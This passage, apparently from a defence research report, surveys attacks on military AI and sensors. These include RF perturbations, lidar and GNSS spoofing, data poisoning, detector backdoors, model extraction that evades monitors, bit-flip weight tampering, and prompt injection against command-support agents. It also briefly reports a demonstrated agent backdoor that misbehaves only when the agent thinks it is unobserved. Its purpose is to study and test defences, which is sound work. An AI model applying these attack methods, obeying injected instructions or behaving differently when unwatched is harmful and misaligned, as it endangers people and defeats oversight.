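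Kim (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, pointed out that earlier attacks ignored the path from attacker to receiver and so could not work under realistic conditions. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) found that a perturbation designed for the path to one receiver fools only that receiver, though an attacker can compute a single perturbation for several receivers. Some recent work still leaves the path out. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026), which studies receivers that decode messages with neural networks, adds the perturbation directly at the antennas with perfect timing. The paper acknowledges that this shows a weakness in the model, not that someone could carry out the attack over the air.

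### Experiments over the air

In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) ran an early test with real transmitters under a US Navy contract. They tried to hide friendly messages from an enemy's modulation classifier by adding perturbations to the signal. The test used two software-defined radios, which shape their signals in software, placed 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres) apart. The classifier's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between those distances, so the perturbations survived transmission. When the perturbations were 14 dB weaker than the signal, they caused under 1% more bit errors for the intended receiver than random noise of equal power.

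The team also broadcast the perturbation from a separate transmitter with random delays, and its effect fell only moderately. They suggest that one well-equipped drone could hide a whole swarm's transmissions this way. But a cable synchronised the two radios' clocks, which would not be possible with an enemy's receiver. In a separate simulation, adding enough noise made universal perturbations ineffective, while perturbations computed for each signal still worked.

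In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors that turn radio signals into spectrograms, which are images of signal strength by frequency and time. An object-detection model then draws a box around each drone's transmissions, as it would around a truck in a photograph. The attacker wants to hide one type of drone while leaving the others visible, because a detector that suddenly reports nothing would arouse suspicion.

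The team computed a waveform about half a millisecond long and transmitted it in a loop. During the computation, they shifted it by random amounts so that it would work without synchronisation, and limited its power to about a tenth of the drone signal's power. For the over-the-air test, they placed the drones in an office at fixed distances from the receiver and ran five detectors on the recordings. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the detectors.

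| Distance | Target drone missed, no attack | Target drone missed, under attack | Other drones missed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.4–3.9% | 71.5–100% | 2.9–6.9% |
| 5 m | 0.2–5.2% | 90.7–100% | 3.7–16.0% |
| 7 m | 1.3–9.6% | 87.5–100% | 3.3–18.3% |

These are high rates for a physical attack, but the attacker had several advantages. The team computed the waveform on substitutes for all five detector designs, so it knew which designs to expect. In digital tests where the substitutes left out the design under attack, the detectors kept an average precision of 0.33 to 0.64, compared with 0.90 to 0.98 on clean signals. The drones were switched on but not flying, and the target stayed on one channel. The over-the-air tests also covered only one drone model, the Mavic 2 Zoom. In digital tests with the Mavic Pro, two of the five detectors kept an average precision of 0.90 or more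 under attack.

Seven metres is a very short range for a drone detector. If the drone carried the transmitter, the drone's signal and the perturbation would travel the same distance, so the ratio between them would stay the same at any range. Both would still weaken relative to the noise in the receiver. Once the drone's signal is only ten times stronger than the noise, a perturbation with a tenth of that signal's power is no stronger than the noise. Given what Sandler and colleagues found about noise, the attack would probably fade at long range before the detector lost the drone's signal. A flight test would be needed to find the range at which that happens.

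### Deceiving radar image recognition

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes pictures of the ground by combining echoes received at many points along the path of an aircraft or satellite. It works at night and through cloud. People find the pictures hard to interpret, so armed forces have a strong reason to use models to recognise the vehicles in them.

An attacker can change such a picture without transmitting anything. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles, sends a radar wave back towards its source and produces a bright spot in the image. Each reflector covers about a quarter of the compass, so four can cover every direction. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) searched for positions and angles at which four reflectors would make a model mislabel a vehicle from any direction. With full access to the model, the attacker succeeded in 69.1% of views.

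Reflectors placed at random, but still covering every direction, succeeded only 7.4% of the time. This comparison is more convincing than the one for camera patches, where a patch of random colours produced most of the effect. Bright spots alone did not fool the radar model, which suggests a weakness in what it had learned. Using eight reflectors raised the attack's success rate to 82.2%. If the attacker knew exactly where the radar would be, a single reflector succeeded up to 99.2% of the time.

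All of these figures come from simulation. Lemeire and colleagues know of no validated flight test of any such attack on SAR recognition. Their simulation leaves out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. The best reflector positions might block a hatch or a sight, and crews would have to realign them if the vehicle shifted relative to its background.

### Phantom and missing objects in lidar

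A lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return. Many thousands of pulses produce a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surroundings. Users value lidar because it measures shape directly, but an attacker can add points to the cloud or remove them.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside laser that uses an infrared camera to track a moving lidar. Earlier physical tests had reached at most 5 km/h and 15 metres. The new device could aim from 110 metres at a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. It hid objects from the lidar in at least 96% of attempts until the vehicle was 20 metres away, its braking distance at that speed.

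Some newer lidars mark their own pulses with a timing pattern and reject pulses without it. Sato and colleagues adapted their attack to this type and hid objects in every attempt, but only until the vehicle was 40 metres away. A vehicle whose lidar recovered at that point would still have twice its braking distance. The team also ran the attack on a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving program, and the vehicle failed to detect a car-sized object and hit it. For safety, they did this test at 5 km/h on a private road. Their high-speed tests were separate and did not use the full driving software.

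Mirrors can do similar damage without a laser. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used about $60 worth of them. A lidar assumes that light travels in a straight line. If a pulse hits a mirror and then another object before coming back the same way, the lidar places the object behind the mirror, at a distance equal to the two legs of the journey added together. The team followed the false points through the software of a real car:

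1. The mapping program marked empty road as occupied.
2. The object detector put a box around the points. With two mirrors it labelled them "unknown", with four it reported a car at 65% confidence, and with six at 74%.
3. The planner treated the box as an obstacle and ordered a stop.
4. The car, which was driving at 8 km/h, braked.

The planner worked as designed, but its input was wrong. In simulation, a car behind the victim failed to brake in time and hit it. In another arrangement, the mirrors deflected pulses from a traffic cone towards the road, and the mapping program marked the cone's position as free. An enemy could use the first arrangement to halt an uncrewed convoy and the second to steer it into an obstacle.

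A thermal camera helped the defenders check whether the car was real, because the phantom gave off no heat. A general rule that two sensors must agree is harder to apply, because an ordinary camera misses real obstacles in the dark. A vehicle that discarded every lidar detection the camera did not confirm would drive into those obstacles.

Attackers can also target lidar with radio energy. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) directed electromagnetic interference at the sensor's internal electronics instead of its optics. They found that the receiving circuit, monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts could all pick up the interference, even with strict electromagnetic compatibility testing. A test plan that covers only laser attacks on lidar would miss this route.

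### From a false position to a wrong path

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the travel times of signals. For each satellite i, it measures

ρᵢ = |p − sᵢ| + cb,

where p is the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the error of the receiver's clock. Measurements from four satellites are enough to solve for the three coordinates of p and for b. A spoofer broadcasts imitations with different delays, each of which changes a measured distance by 300 metres per microsecond. If the imitations are stronger than the real signals and consistent with one another, the receiver calculates a plausible but false position. Encrypted military signals prevent an enemy from inventing new ones, although the enemy can still record and rebroadcast them.

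An error in the receiver's reported position displaces the vehicle by the same distance in the opposite direction. If the vehicle's true position is p and the receiver reports p + e, the planner steers until p + e equals the waypoint w, which leaves the vehicle at w − e. A drone whose reported position is 50 metres too far east therefore arrives 50 metres west of its goal, while its instruments show that it is exactly on course.

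Under the definitions used earlier, this is an ordinary EW attack if conventional software follows the waypoints. It is an attack on an AI-enabled system if a model depends on the position, for instance to identify which vehicle in view the system was sent to find.

Vehicles that navigate without satellites have a similar weakness. Many compare each lidar scan with the previous one and infer their own movement from the shift that best aligns the two. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that a laser attack on real ground vehicles caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular positioning programs. The attack worked best in open places with few features to match.

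*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to places full of features. The laser creates a false wall that moves back and forth, and the positioning software wrongly shifts its estimate of the vehicle's position to account for the movement. In simulation, the attack caused an error of at least three metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a wall that stayed still. Indoors, with a real sensor and laser, the rate was nearly 100%. That figure comes from running the software 100 times on each recording with different random starting values, so it measures the software's consistency more than how often the laser would succeed in new places.

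Whether a false lidar position leads the vehicle off course depends on how its software combines sensor data. In *SoK* (2025), which traces sensor attacks through whole driving systems, an error in the lidar's motion estimate becomes an error in the vehicle's position, and then makes the vehicle drift, only if the lidar dominates the combination.

Nagata and colleagues therefore compare the movement estimated from lidar with that estimated from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and cannot be affected by a laser. When the two estimates differ by more than a set amount, the vehicle ignores the lidar and navigates by the inertial sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, the check detected 97% of attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

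The same check works against satellite spoofing, but only for a limited time, because a constant acceleration error a produces a position error of ½at². An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² therefore produces a position error of 18 metres after one minute. An attacker can also avoid triggering the alarm by shifting the reported position slowly. If the check tolerates a disagreement of 0.2 metres per second, the attacker can shift the position by 12 metres a minute. Nagata and colleagues found that their defence suppressed abrupt errors, so gradual errors are an obvious case for testers to add.

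### Jammers and radars that learn

A traditional jammer compares the signals it receives with a library of known radars and plays back a prepared response. It has no response ready when a radar's software creates a new waveform. DARPA began work on this problem in 2010 with Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, which dealt with radios, and started Adaptive Radar Countermeasures in 2012, according to *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025).

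The jammer in the 2010 project was to detect and characterise an unfamiliar signal, learn how to jam it, and assess whether the jamming worked. Reinforcement learning suits this cycle. In a common version, the jammer keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how well action a, such as jamming a certain frequency, works in situation s. After each attempt it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

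Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, α sets the speed of learning and γ sets how much future rewards count. The reward is hard to measure because a jammer has no access to the enemy's radar screen, so r has to be estimated from outward signs, such as whether the radar changes frequency. A radar crew who understood this could fake those signs so that the jammer learns the wrong behaviour.

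Radars can learn in the same way. The survey *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) describes a radar that sends pulses at a high rate to find the direction of each jammer, then reshapes its beam so that little energy goes that way. In *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025), one network identifies the type of jamming, and a second uses the result to choose the radar's next waveform. The simulated jammer attacks the frequency the radar used last.

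A simple game shows why success against such a jammer proves little. Suppose that the radar picks one of ten frequencies for each pulse and the jammer can block one. If the jammer always blocks the frequency of the previous pulse, a radar that never uses the same frequency twice in a row escapes every time. A jammer that learns this habit blocks one of the other nine instead and succeeds 11% of the time. If the radar steps through the frequencies in a fixed order, a jammer that learns the order succeeds every time. If the radar chooses at random, any jammer succeeds only 10% of the time, however well it learns. The survey similarly criticises the research because even studies that allow for a strategic jammer mostly model a static game or a single round of interaction.

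The measured results from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this contest. In *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide where to place radars when the enemy is jamming. It matched the coverage of evolutionary algorithms, which improve a plan by trial and selection, and produced its plans about 7,000 times faster. That speed helps a commander who has to redeploy quickly, but the paper does not cover how a radar and a jammer respond to each other.

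In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked the network that a radar uses to recognise jamming. Their jammer creates false targets by sending back delayed copies of the radar's pulse. Each microsecond of delay makes a target appear 150 metres farther away. The jammer also adds a perturbation so that the radar misidentifies the type of jamming. If the radar uses that identification to choose its next waveform, it could choose the wrong countermeasure.

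The perturbation must not spoil the false targets. A radar compares incoming signals with its own pulse, which strengthens accurate copies of the pulse and spreads everything else out as background noise. If the noise rises too far, the radar can detect that something is wrong. Xing and colleagues computed perturbations under random changes of timing, phase and noise, and tested them on nine networks, using one as the substitute and a different one as the target network each time. The average success rate was 10.36% higher than with the best earlier method. After the radar's processing, the false targets kept their full strength and the added noise stayed within the radar's tolerance.

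The test ran entirely in simulation, with simple random noise and no real antennas. The attacker also knew the form in which the radar's network receives its data. Even so, the test addresses a constraint missing from most attacks on stored data: a perturbation is useless to a jammer if it ruins the jamming.

By December 2025, armed forces had deployed some electronic warfare tools that can learn for use in testing and evaluation, but had not yet put them into full operational use, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. One reason for caution is that it is hard to validate a jammer beforehand if it changes its behaviour in the field.

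### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the clearest recent evidence of what electronic attack does to uncrewed systems. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, notes that satellite navigation jamming and communications blackouts have shaped combat there. Both sides have responded with drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, and with software that keeps a drone on its target after the radio link fails.

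This is evidence of attacks on links and navigation, not on AI models. A drone that still hits its target after losing its link shows that onboard autonomy can make up for jamming, but not how the drone's recognition software would handle an attack on the software itself.

To establish that the AI itself was attacked, investigators would need recordings from the drone showing that an emission or object changed the model's output while the rest of the system worked. A wreck rarely provides this evidence. Kunertova warns that foreign interference becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary failure as AI-enabled systems grow more complex. Armed forces also have good reasons to keep such findings secret, so the lack of confirmed public cases does not mean that none have occurred.

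At a workshop for Kunertova's study, experts considered how NATO should respond to a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to missiles or cyber operations. Jamming will matter even more as drones become more autonomous, but blocking the radio link achieves little against a drone that needs neither a pilot nor satellites. The defender would have to attack the drone's sensors or the model that interprets them.

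## Attacks through data, software and the model itself

An enemy can also attack a model without going near its sensors, by corrupting its training data, planting a hidden fault in the model, copying it, or tampering with its weights or the software that runs it. Such an attack can take place months before a mission, on a computer in another country. Language models are also vulnerable to instructions in the text they read.

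### Poisoned training data

An intruder or a disloyal employee can poison a detector by altering its stored training images. An outsider can poison public data, which military developers use because they have few images of their own. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. Large image collections are often spread over many websites, and some of the domains expire. An attacker who buys an expired domain can serve altered images to every developer who still downloads from it.

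Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, tested data poisoning on vehicle detectors at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They blended a small coloured square into some of the training images and changed the labels to "military truck", so that the detector would learn to report a truck wherever the square appeared. The table gives the range of results across two detectors and nine sizes of square, though the team tried the 20% rate on only one detector. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found.

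| Training images poisoned | F1 score on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94–95% | – |
| 20% | 88–92% | 5–10% |
| 30% | 77–86% | 17–39% |
| 40% | 62–77% | 35–52% |

The attacker had to poison 40% of the images to succeed about half the time, and the detector then did so badly on clean images that an ordinary accuracy test would catch the problem. Much of the success may not have come from the square, because the detectors also mistook clean images for trucks, often as frequently as images with the square. The small collection may explain part of this, since the original version of the attack succeeded 48.5% and 75.7% of the time on two larger public collections with 30% of the images poisoned.

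Language models can be poisoned with far less data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned examples were enough to make models produce gibberish when their input contained a trigger. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on 20 times more clean data. A subtler fault than gibberish might take more examples.

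Developers can screen the data before training. Liezenga and colleagues built a screening program that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network learns from ordinary photographs, so it reconstructs unusual patches badly, and the program flags any image with a region of unusually high error. On the military images it scored 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The score is the chance that the program rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one.

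Half the images in that test were poisoned, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. Suppose a screening program catches 90% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a collection of 100,000 images, of which 250 are poisoned, it would flag 225 poisoned images and 9,975 clean ones, and staff would have to separate them. The program could also miss triggers that are ordinary objects. Reese and colleagues describe attacks that use a natural feature, such as a red car, and change only the labels.

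### Backdoors and the tests that miss them

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the detector to work normally until the trigger appears. Poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to do this to an object detector. In tests by Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, one data-only attack made 29% of marked objects vanish from one detector's output and 98% from another's. The team therefore assumed a stronger attacker who controls the training itself, such as a contractor or someone who has broken into a cloud service. This attacker adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

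L = L_det + λ Σ −log[1 − σ(z − τ)].

L_det is the detector's normal error, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum covers every predicted box that overlaps an object marked with the trigger. For each box, z is the score for the object's true class, τ is a threshold, and σ converts the difference between z and τ into a number between 0 and 1. If the detector confidently gives a marked truck its true label, σ approaches 1 and the penalty grows without limit. Training therefore lowers that score only for marked trucks, and the detector fails to report them.

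This method made three detectors miss 97% to 98% of marked objects in a test on everyday photographs. Average precision on clean pictures fell by 0.9 to 6 percentage points. In photographs of real traffic signs with a physical marker on them, 60% to 85% of the signs went undetected. The trigger was a plain blue square. Distance would blur it less than the finely detailed patches described earlier, though the camera would still have to resolve it.

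An ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor for a simple reason. Measured accuracy on n test images is

A = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where the term in the sum is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let g be a backdoored model that gives the same answers as the clean model f on every image without the trigger. If no image in a 10,000-image test set contains the trigger, every term is the same for both models. If f scores 95%, so does g, even if g misses every marked truck in the world.

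A few marked images in a test set would do little to reveal a backdoor. Ten among 10,000 could lower the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, while the score of a 95% accurate model varies by about 0.2 points by chance from one test set of that size to another. Real backdoors may also lower accuracy on clean images slightly, as in Dunnett and colleagues' tests, but testers would notice only if they had a clean version of the model for comparison, which a contractor who planted the backdoor would be unlikely to supply.

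Testers cannot find the trigger by trying every pattern either. A grid of four by four squares in eight colours has 8¹⁶, or 281 trillion, possible patterns. At 1,000 patterns a second, testing them all would take almost 9,000 years for one position on one vehicle. The National Academies committee recommended its monitor for attacks that lower overall performance, but a backdoor that hides only marked trucks might not lower it.

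Specialised detectors examine the model itself. Reese and colleagues report on TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, in which teams had to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Two methods worked best. Weight analysis checks the weights for statistical oddities without running the model, which is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that switches the model to a wrong answer. It takes more computation but was arguably more successful.

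Detection depended on the kind of backdoor. In a round on language models, the four best detectors found every backdoor when the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Against a small set of models with less reliable triggers, some of the four did much worse, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, less reliable triggers made little difference. An attacker who can show the trigger many times might accept an unreliable one to lower the risk of detection.

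TrojAI's detectors also raised false alarms, because clean models learn shortcuts too, such as relying on grass to recognise a cow. An enemy can exploit these shortcuts like a planted trigger, so finding one is useful even if nobody put it there. Removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. After Dunnett and colleagues retrained their models on 50 or 100 clean images, the models still failed to detect more than 40% of marked objects in most cases.

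### Copying a model

To steal a model file, an attacker needs a network intrusion, an insider or a captured device, but copying a model requires only the ability to send it inputs and read its answers. The attacker trains a substitute on these pairs until it behaves like the original. Accuracy tests cannot reveal the copying because it does not change the original.

Defenders can look for signs of copying in the pattern of queries. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues tested a well-known defence of this kind, PRADA, in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, presented in May 2026. PRADA analyses the intervals between a client's successive queries and raises an alarm when they no longer follow the expected bell-shaped distribution. In the experiment, it started analysing queries only after the same client had sent 50.

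The team, from the defence company Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, used a model that reads handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. The attacker was allowed 2,500 queries to copy it. In one scenario a single client sent them all, and in the other three 400 clients sent them in strict rotation. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of attack queries that the defence flagged.

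| Scenario | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client, clients checked separately | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients, checked separately | – | 0% | 0% |
| 400 clients, queries pooled | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| 400 clients, queries pooled, 99% harmless traffic | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

With 400 clients, each sent only six or seven queries, so the analysis never started. Any defence that watches one client at a time needs a minimum number of queries to detect a pattern, and an attacker with enough clients can keep each one below that minimum. Lowering the minimum does not solve the problem, because six queries from a thief look much like six from an honest user.

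Pooling all the queries made the pattern visible again until the attackers mixed in harmless traffic. The pooled defence then had a precision of 1%, as the last row of the table shows. Only 1% of the queries were hostile, so flagging every query would have given the same precision, and the defence was no longer distinguishing hostile traffic from harmless traffic. However, the added traffic increased the attack to about 250,000 queries, or 625 per client, so a strict limit on queries would have slowed it down.

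Digit recognition is a much simpler task than finding vehicles, and the study measured how well the defence detected the queries, not how good the copies were. The attackers also had 400 identities, which are easy to get on a public service but hard to get on a closed military network, where each client needs valid credentials. Schwarzer and colleagues recommend defences that track how much information the queries extract in total, regardless of which client sends them.

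### Tampering with weights and software

An attacker who can write to the model file, the computer's memory or the surrounding software can change the model after training. Many attackers have tried to get in through shared files. Researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a study from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories. The models exploited a common file format that can run hidden code as soon as someone loads the model.

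Changing a single bit in memory can ruin a model. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes an attack in which a program repeatedly reads the same parts of a graphics processor's memory until a bit in a neighbouring part flips. One flipped bit cut the accuracy of image models from 80% to below 0.5%. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits for the exponent. Changing the highest of these five bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655 and far outweighs the other values in the calculation. Only two of the four bit flips tested did such damage, and the drop to below 0.5% was the worst result of 50 attempts. The attacker has to run a program on the same processor as the model, which is more plausible in a shared data centre than on a drone.

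A collapse of this size is easy to notice. It is harder to notice a selective change, such as one Smith and Ingram cite that makes a face recognition system fail only for chosen people. Developers can detect altered files with a checksum, a short number computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it, or with a digital signature, which also confirms who issued the file. Neither helps if the model already had a backdoor when the developer signed it, or if a bit flips in memory after loading. To protect against bit flips, *Securing AI Systems* (2025) recommends storing data at random places in memory, which makes it harder for an attacker to target a particular weight.

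Attackers can also exploit compression, which developers often use to fit a model on a small computer, for instance by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram cite attacks in which the compression itself activates the fault. Testers would miss it if they examined only the full-size model, so they need to examine the exact file that the drone will run.

### Hidden instructions to command-support agents

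Armed forces have adopted language models quickly. In August 2026, the US Defense Department added ChatGPT and Grok to its AI portal, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By September, the portal had about half a million "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). The portal is a general tool rather than a command system, but similar models can act as agents that search databases, draft orders and send messages for a commander's staff.

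An agent of this kind receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in a document. For example, an officer might ask an agent to summarise the night's reports, one of which is a captured document containing instructions to the agent. The agent may treat these as part of its task and leave out a report or send a file to the wrong place. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that such instructions can change which tool an agent uses, what it enters into the tool and how it interprets the result.

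The attacker only needs a way to get text in front of the agent, without access to the model or the network. This is easy in intelligence work, which involves reading material written by the enemy. Agents that defend networks face the same danger, because an intruder can influence what appears in the logs they read.

Published success rates for these attacks soon go out of date. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, cites a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which hidden instructions redirected an agent based on GPT-4 about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to the models available to military staff in 2026. The review concludes that defences reduce the risk without removing it. Developers can train a model to give more weight to trusted instructions, or have it process outside text separately so that the text cannot alter the main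 instructions.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews 78 papers, warns that separation can make agents much less useful for complex tasks, because real work often requires an agent to act on what it reads. For example, an agent that never followed instructions in messages could not act on an order sent by message from headquarters.

An enemy can also mislead an agent with false reports that contain no instructions. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on military decisions. When 40% of the intelligence was contradictory, the score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models tended to choose one version of events and ignore the contradictions. Filters that look for hidden instructions would not catch such reports, because they look like ordinary ones.

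Agents can have backdoors too. Reese and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an agent first judged whether a person was monitoring it and misbehaved only if it concluded that nobody was. This complicates testing before use, because a test is a form of monitoring. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) addresses testing before use.

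### Is intrusion more practical than mathematics?

Smith and Ingram write that cyber attacks on the AI in a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, "assuming cyber access". Known incidents support this claim, at least for civilian systems. Reese and colleagues list malicious model files, thefts by employees and an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged a model's training. They know of no backdoor (a hidden trigger in a model) used outside research. Backdoors may be more common than this suggests, however, because a good one passes ordinary tests, while a stolen file or malicious code often leaves traces.

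The condition about access matters because an attacker's chance of success is the chance of getting access multiplied by the chance that the attack then works. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance of reaching a drone's model and a 95% chance of ruining it once there. The overall chance of success is 1.9%. A patch on a truck that the drone is certain to film needs no intrusion, so even if it works on only 10% of passes, it is about five times as likely to succeed. If the intruder had a 50% chance of getting in, the overall chance would rise to 47.5%, well above the patch's 10%.

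Liezenga and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Smith and Ingram. They think strict cybersecurity makes it improbable that an enemy could electronically alter a military system's images during a mission, so they chose a printed patch. But their attack also requires poisoned training data, which an enemy can supply without an intrusion only if the developers take the poisoned images from a public source.

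Sometimes the enemy can reach only the sensors. A drone flying over enemy territory with its radio link off gives an intruder almost nothing to connect to, but the enemy controls what the drone films. The National Academies committee wants red teams to study this case separately, with an attacker who never breaches the network and relies on camouflage, concealment and denial.

The two kinds of attack also differ in scale and timing. A tampered update can affect every drone that installs it, while an adversarial patch protects only the truck it is attached to. But an intrusion may take months to prepare, whereas troops can put out a decoy on the morning they need it. The defender can also undo an intrusion by restoring a clean copy of the model.

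An enemy can also combine these attacks, as in the earlier example of an intruder who steals a model's weights to compute an adversarial patch. Testers who test the intrusion and the patch separately may underestimate the patch, because they will use one made without access to the model.

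## Building a combined cyber and electromagnetic scenario

A cyber-electromagnetic scenario is a scripted test that combines software intrusion and electromagnetic attack against one mission. An enemy can combine the two freely, but testers often work in separate teams with their own plans and ranges. The scenario gives them a common script, with a mission for the blue team to carry out and an attack chain for the red team to follow.

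Two manuals from the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) contain detailed public rules for this work. Manual 5000.99, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), covers operational tests and live-fire tests, which expose a system to real threats. Manual 5000.103, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), covers developmental tests. Neither manual contains a ready-made scenario, so test teams have to build one for each system.

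### From the mission to the ways in

Gutierrez del Arroyo used the example of a fictional bomber carrying a guided munition. This kind of analysis starts with the mission, because an attack matters to a commander only if it changes the outcome. The bomber must reach its release point and drop the munition, which must then hit the right target. The team breaks these tasks into functions, such as navigation and target recognition, and works out how losing each one would affect the mission.

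The Department of Defense also asks for a description of the friendly, neutral and enemy transmitters in the area, including their frequencies, power and positions, and how these change during the mission. Its manual distinguishes a congested spectrum, where other signals interfere, from a contested one, where an enemy attacks. The bomber needs at least one run in a congested spectrum with no attack, because otherwise the team may blame a jammer for interference from a television mast.

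The team then lists every point where an attacker could get in, which testers call the attack surface. The Department of War counts AI models, cloud services, suppliers, contractors' networks and the radio spectrum as part of it. Its manual treats antennas and waveforms as possible routes for a cyber attack, because a radio that decodes messages is also a computer that accepts outside input.

Gutierrez del Arroyo's example has 36 possible attack vectors. A list that long is of little use until the team has linked each vector to a function. The table shows a few illustrative links for an aircraft of this kind.

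| Entry point | Function it reaches | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Ground network that loads mission data | Navigation and target recognition | The munition flies with false data |
| Satellite navigation antenna | Navigation | The munition loses its position or gets a wrong one |
| The munition's camera | Target recognition | The model picks the wrong object |
| Data link to the bomber | Changes of target in flight | A new target does not arrive |

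One serious weakness stands out in the example, and it is in a ground network. That location is plausible because an aircraft in flight has few connections, which an outsider has to reach by radio. On the ground, the aircraft exchanges data with planning and maintenance computers, which are connected to other computers.

The team also has to decide where the attacker starts. The Department of Defense lists three starting positions for cyber tests: no access, remote access only, and both physical and remote access. Testers must try each one that applies to the system. These positions differ from the access levels described earlier, which concern knowledge of the AI model. An attacker may have captured a munition but be unable to read the model inside it, or may have stolen the weights of an aircraft's AI model without ever having been near the aircraft.

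### Choosing which attacks to portray

Threat intelligence narrows the list. Both manuals tell testers to portray the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. For the bomber, the most likely might be satellite navigation jamming, which has been common in Ukraine, and the most dangerous might be an intrusion that nobody notices before take-off. When intelligence on particular enemy equipment is incomplete, as it often is, the Department of Defense advises planners to consider families of threats, such as all jammers of a certain type.

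Attack catalogues help the team find gaps in its list. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. It groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access to a model, preparing an attack on it or causing harm with it, and includes case studies. The team can go through the stages and ask whether each technique could work against the munition. However, a catalogue does not show how likely any technique is against a particular weapon. ATLAS also concentrates on AI, so the team has to add jamming and spoofing from electronic warfare sources, many of which are classified.

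The team can then try out the attacks in a tabletop analysis, a structured discussion that uses no equipment. The Department of War requires a risk assessment that includes such a wargame, and gives the department's *Cyber Table Top Guide* as one example of a method. A round might go as follows:

1. The people playing the enemy propose a step, such as altering a file on the ground network.
2. Design engineers judge whether the system would allow it.
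3. Operators and network defenders explain what they would notice and how they would respond.
4. The group estimates the likelihood of success and the harm to the mission.
5. The enemy players choose their next step in the light of the result.

The assessment produces detailed attack scenarios, a ranked list of possible weaknesses and recommendations for tests. The manual adds that the results should inform later testing without limiting it. This is sensible because participants can only discuss weaknesses they think of.

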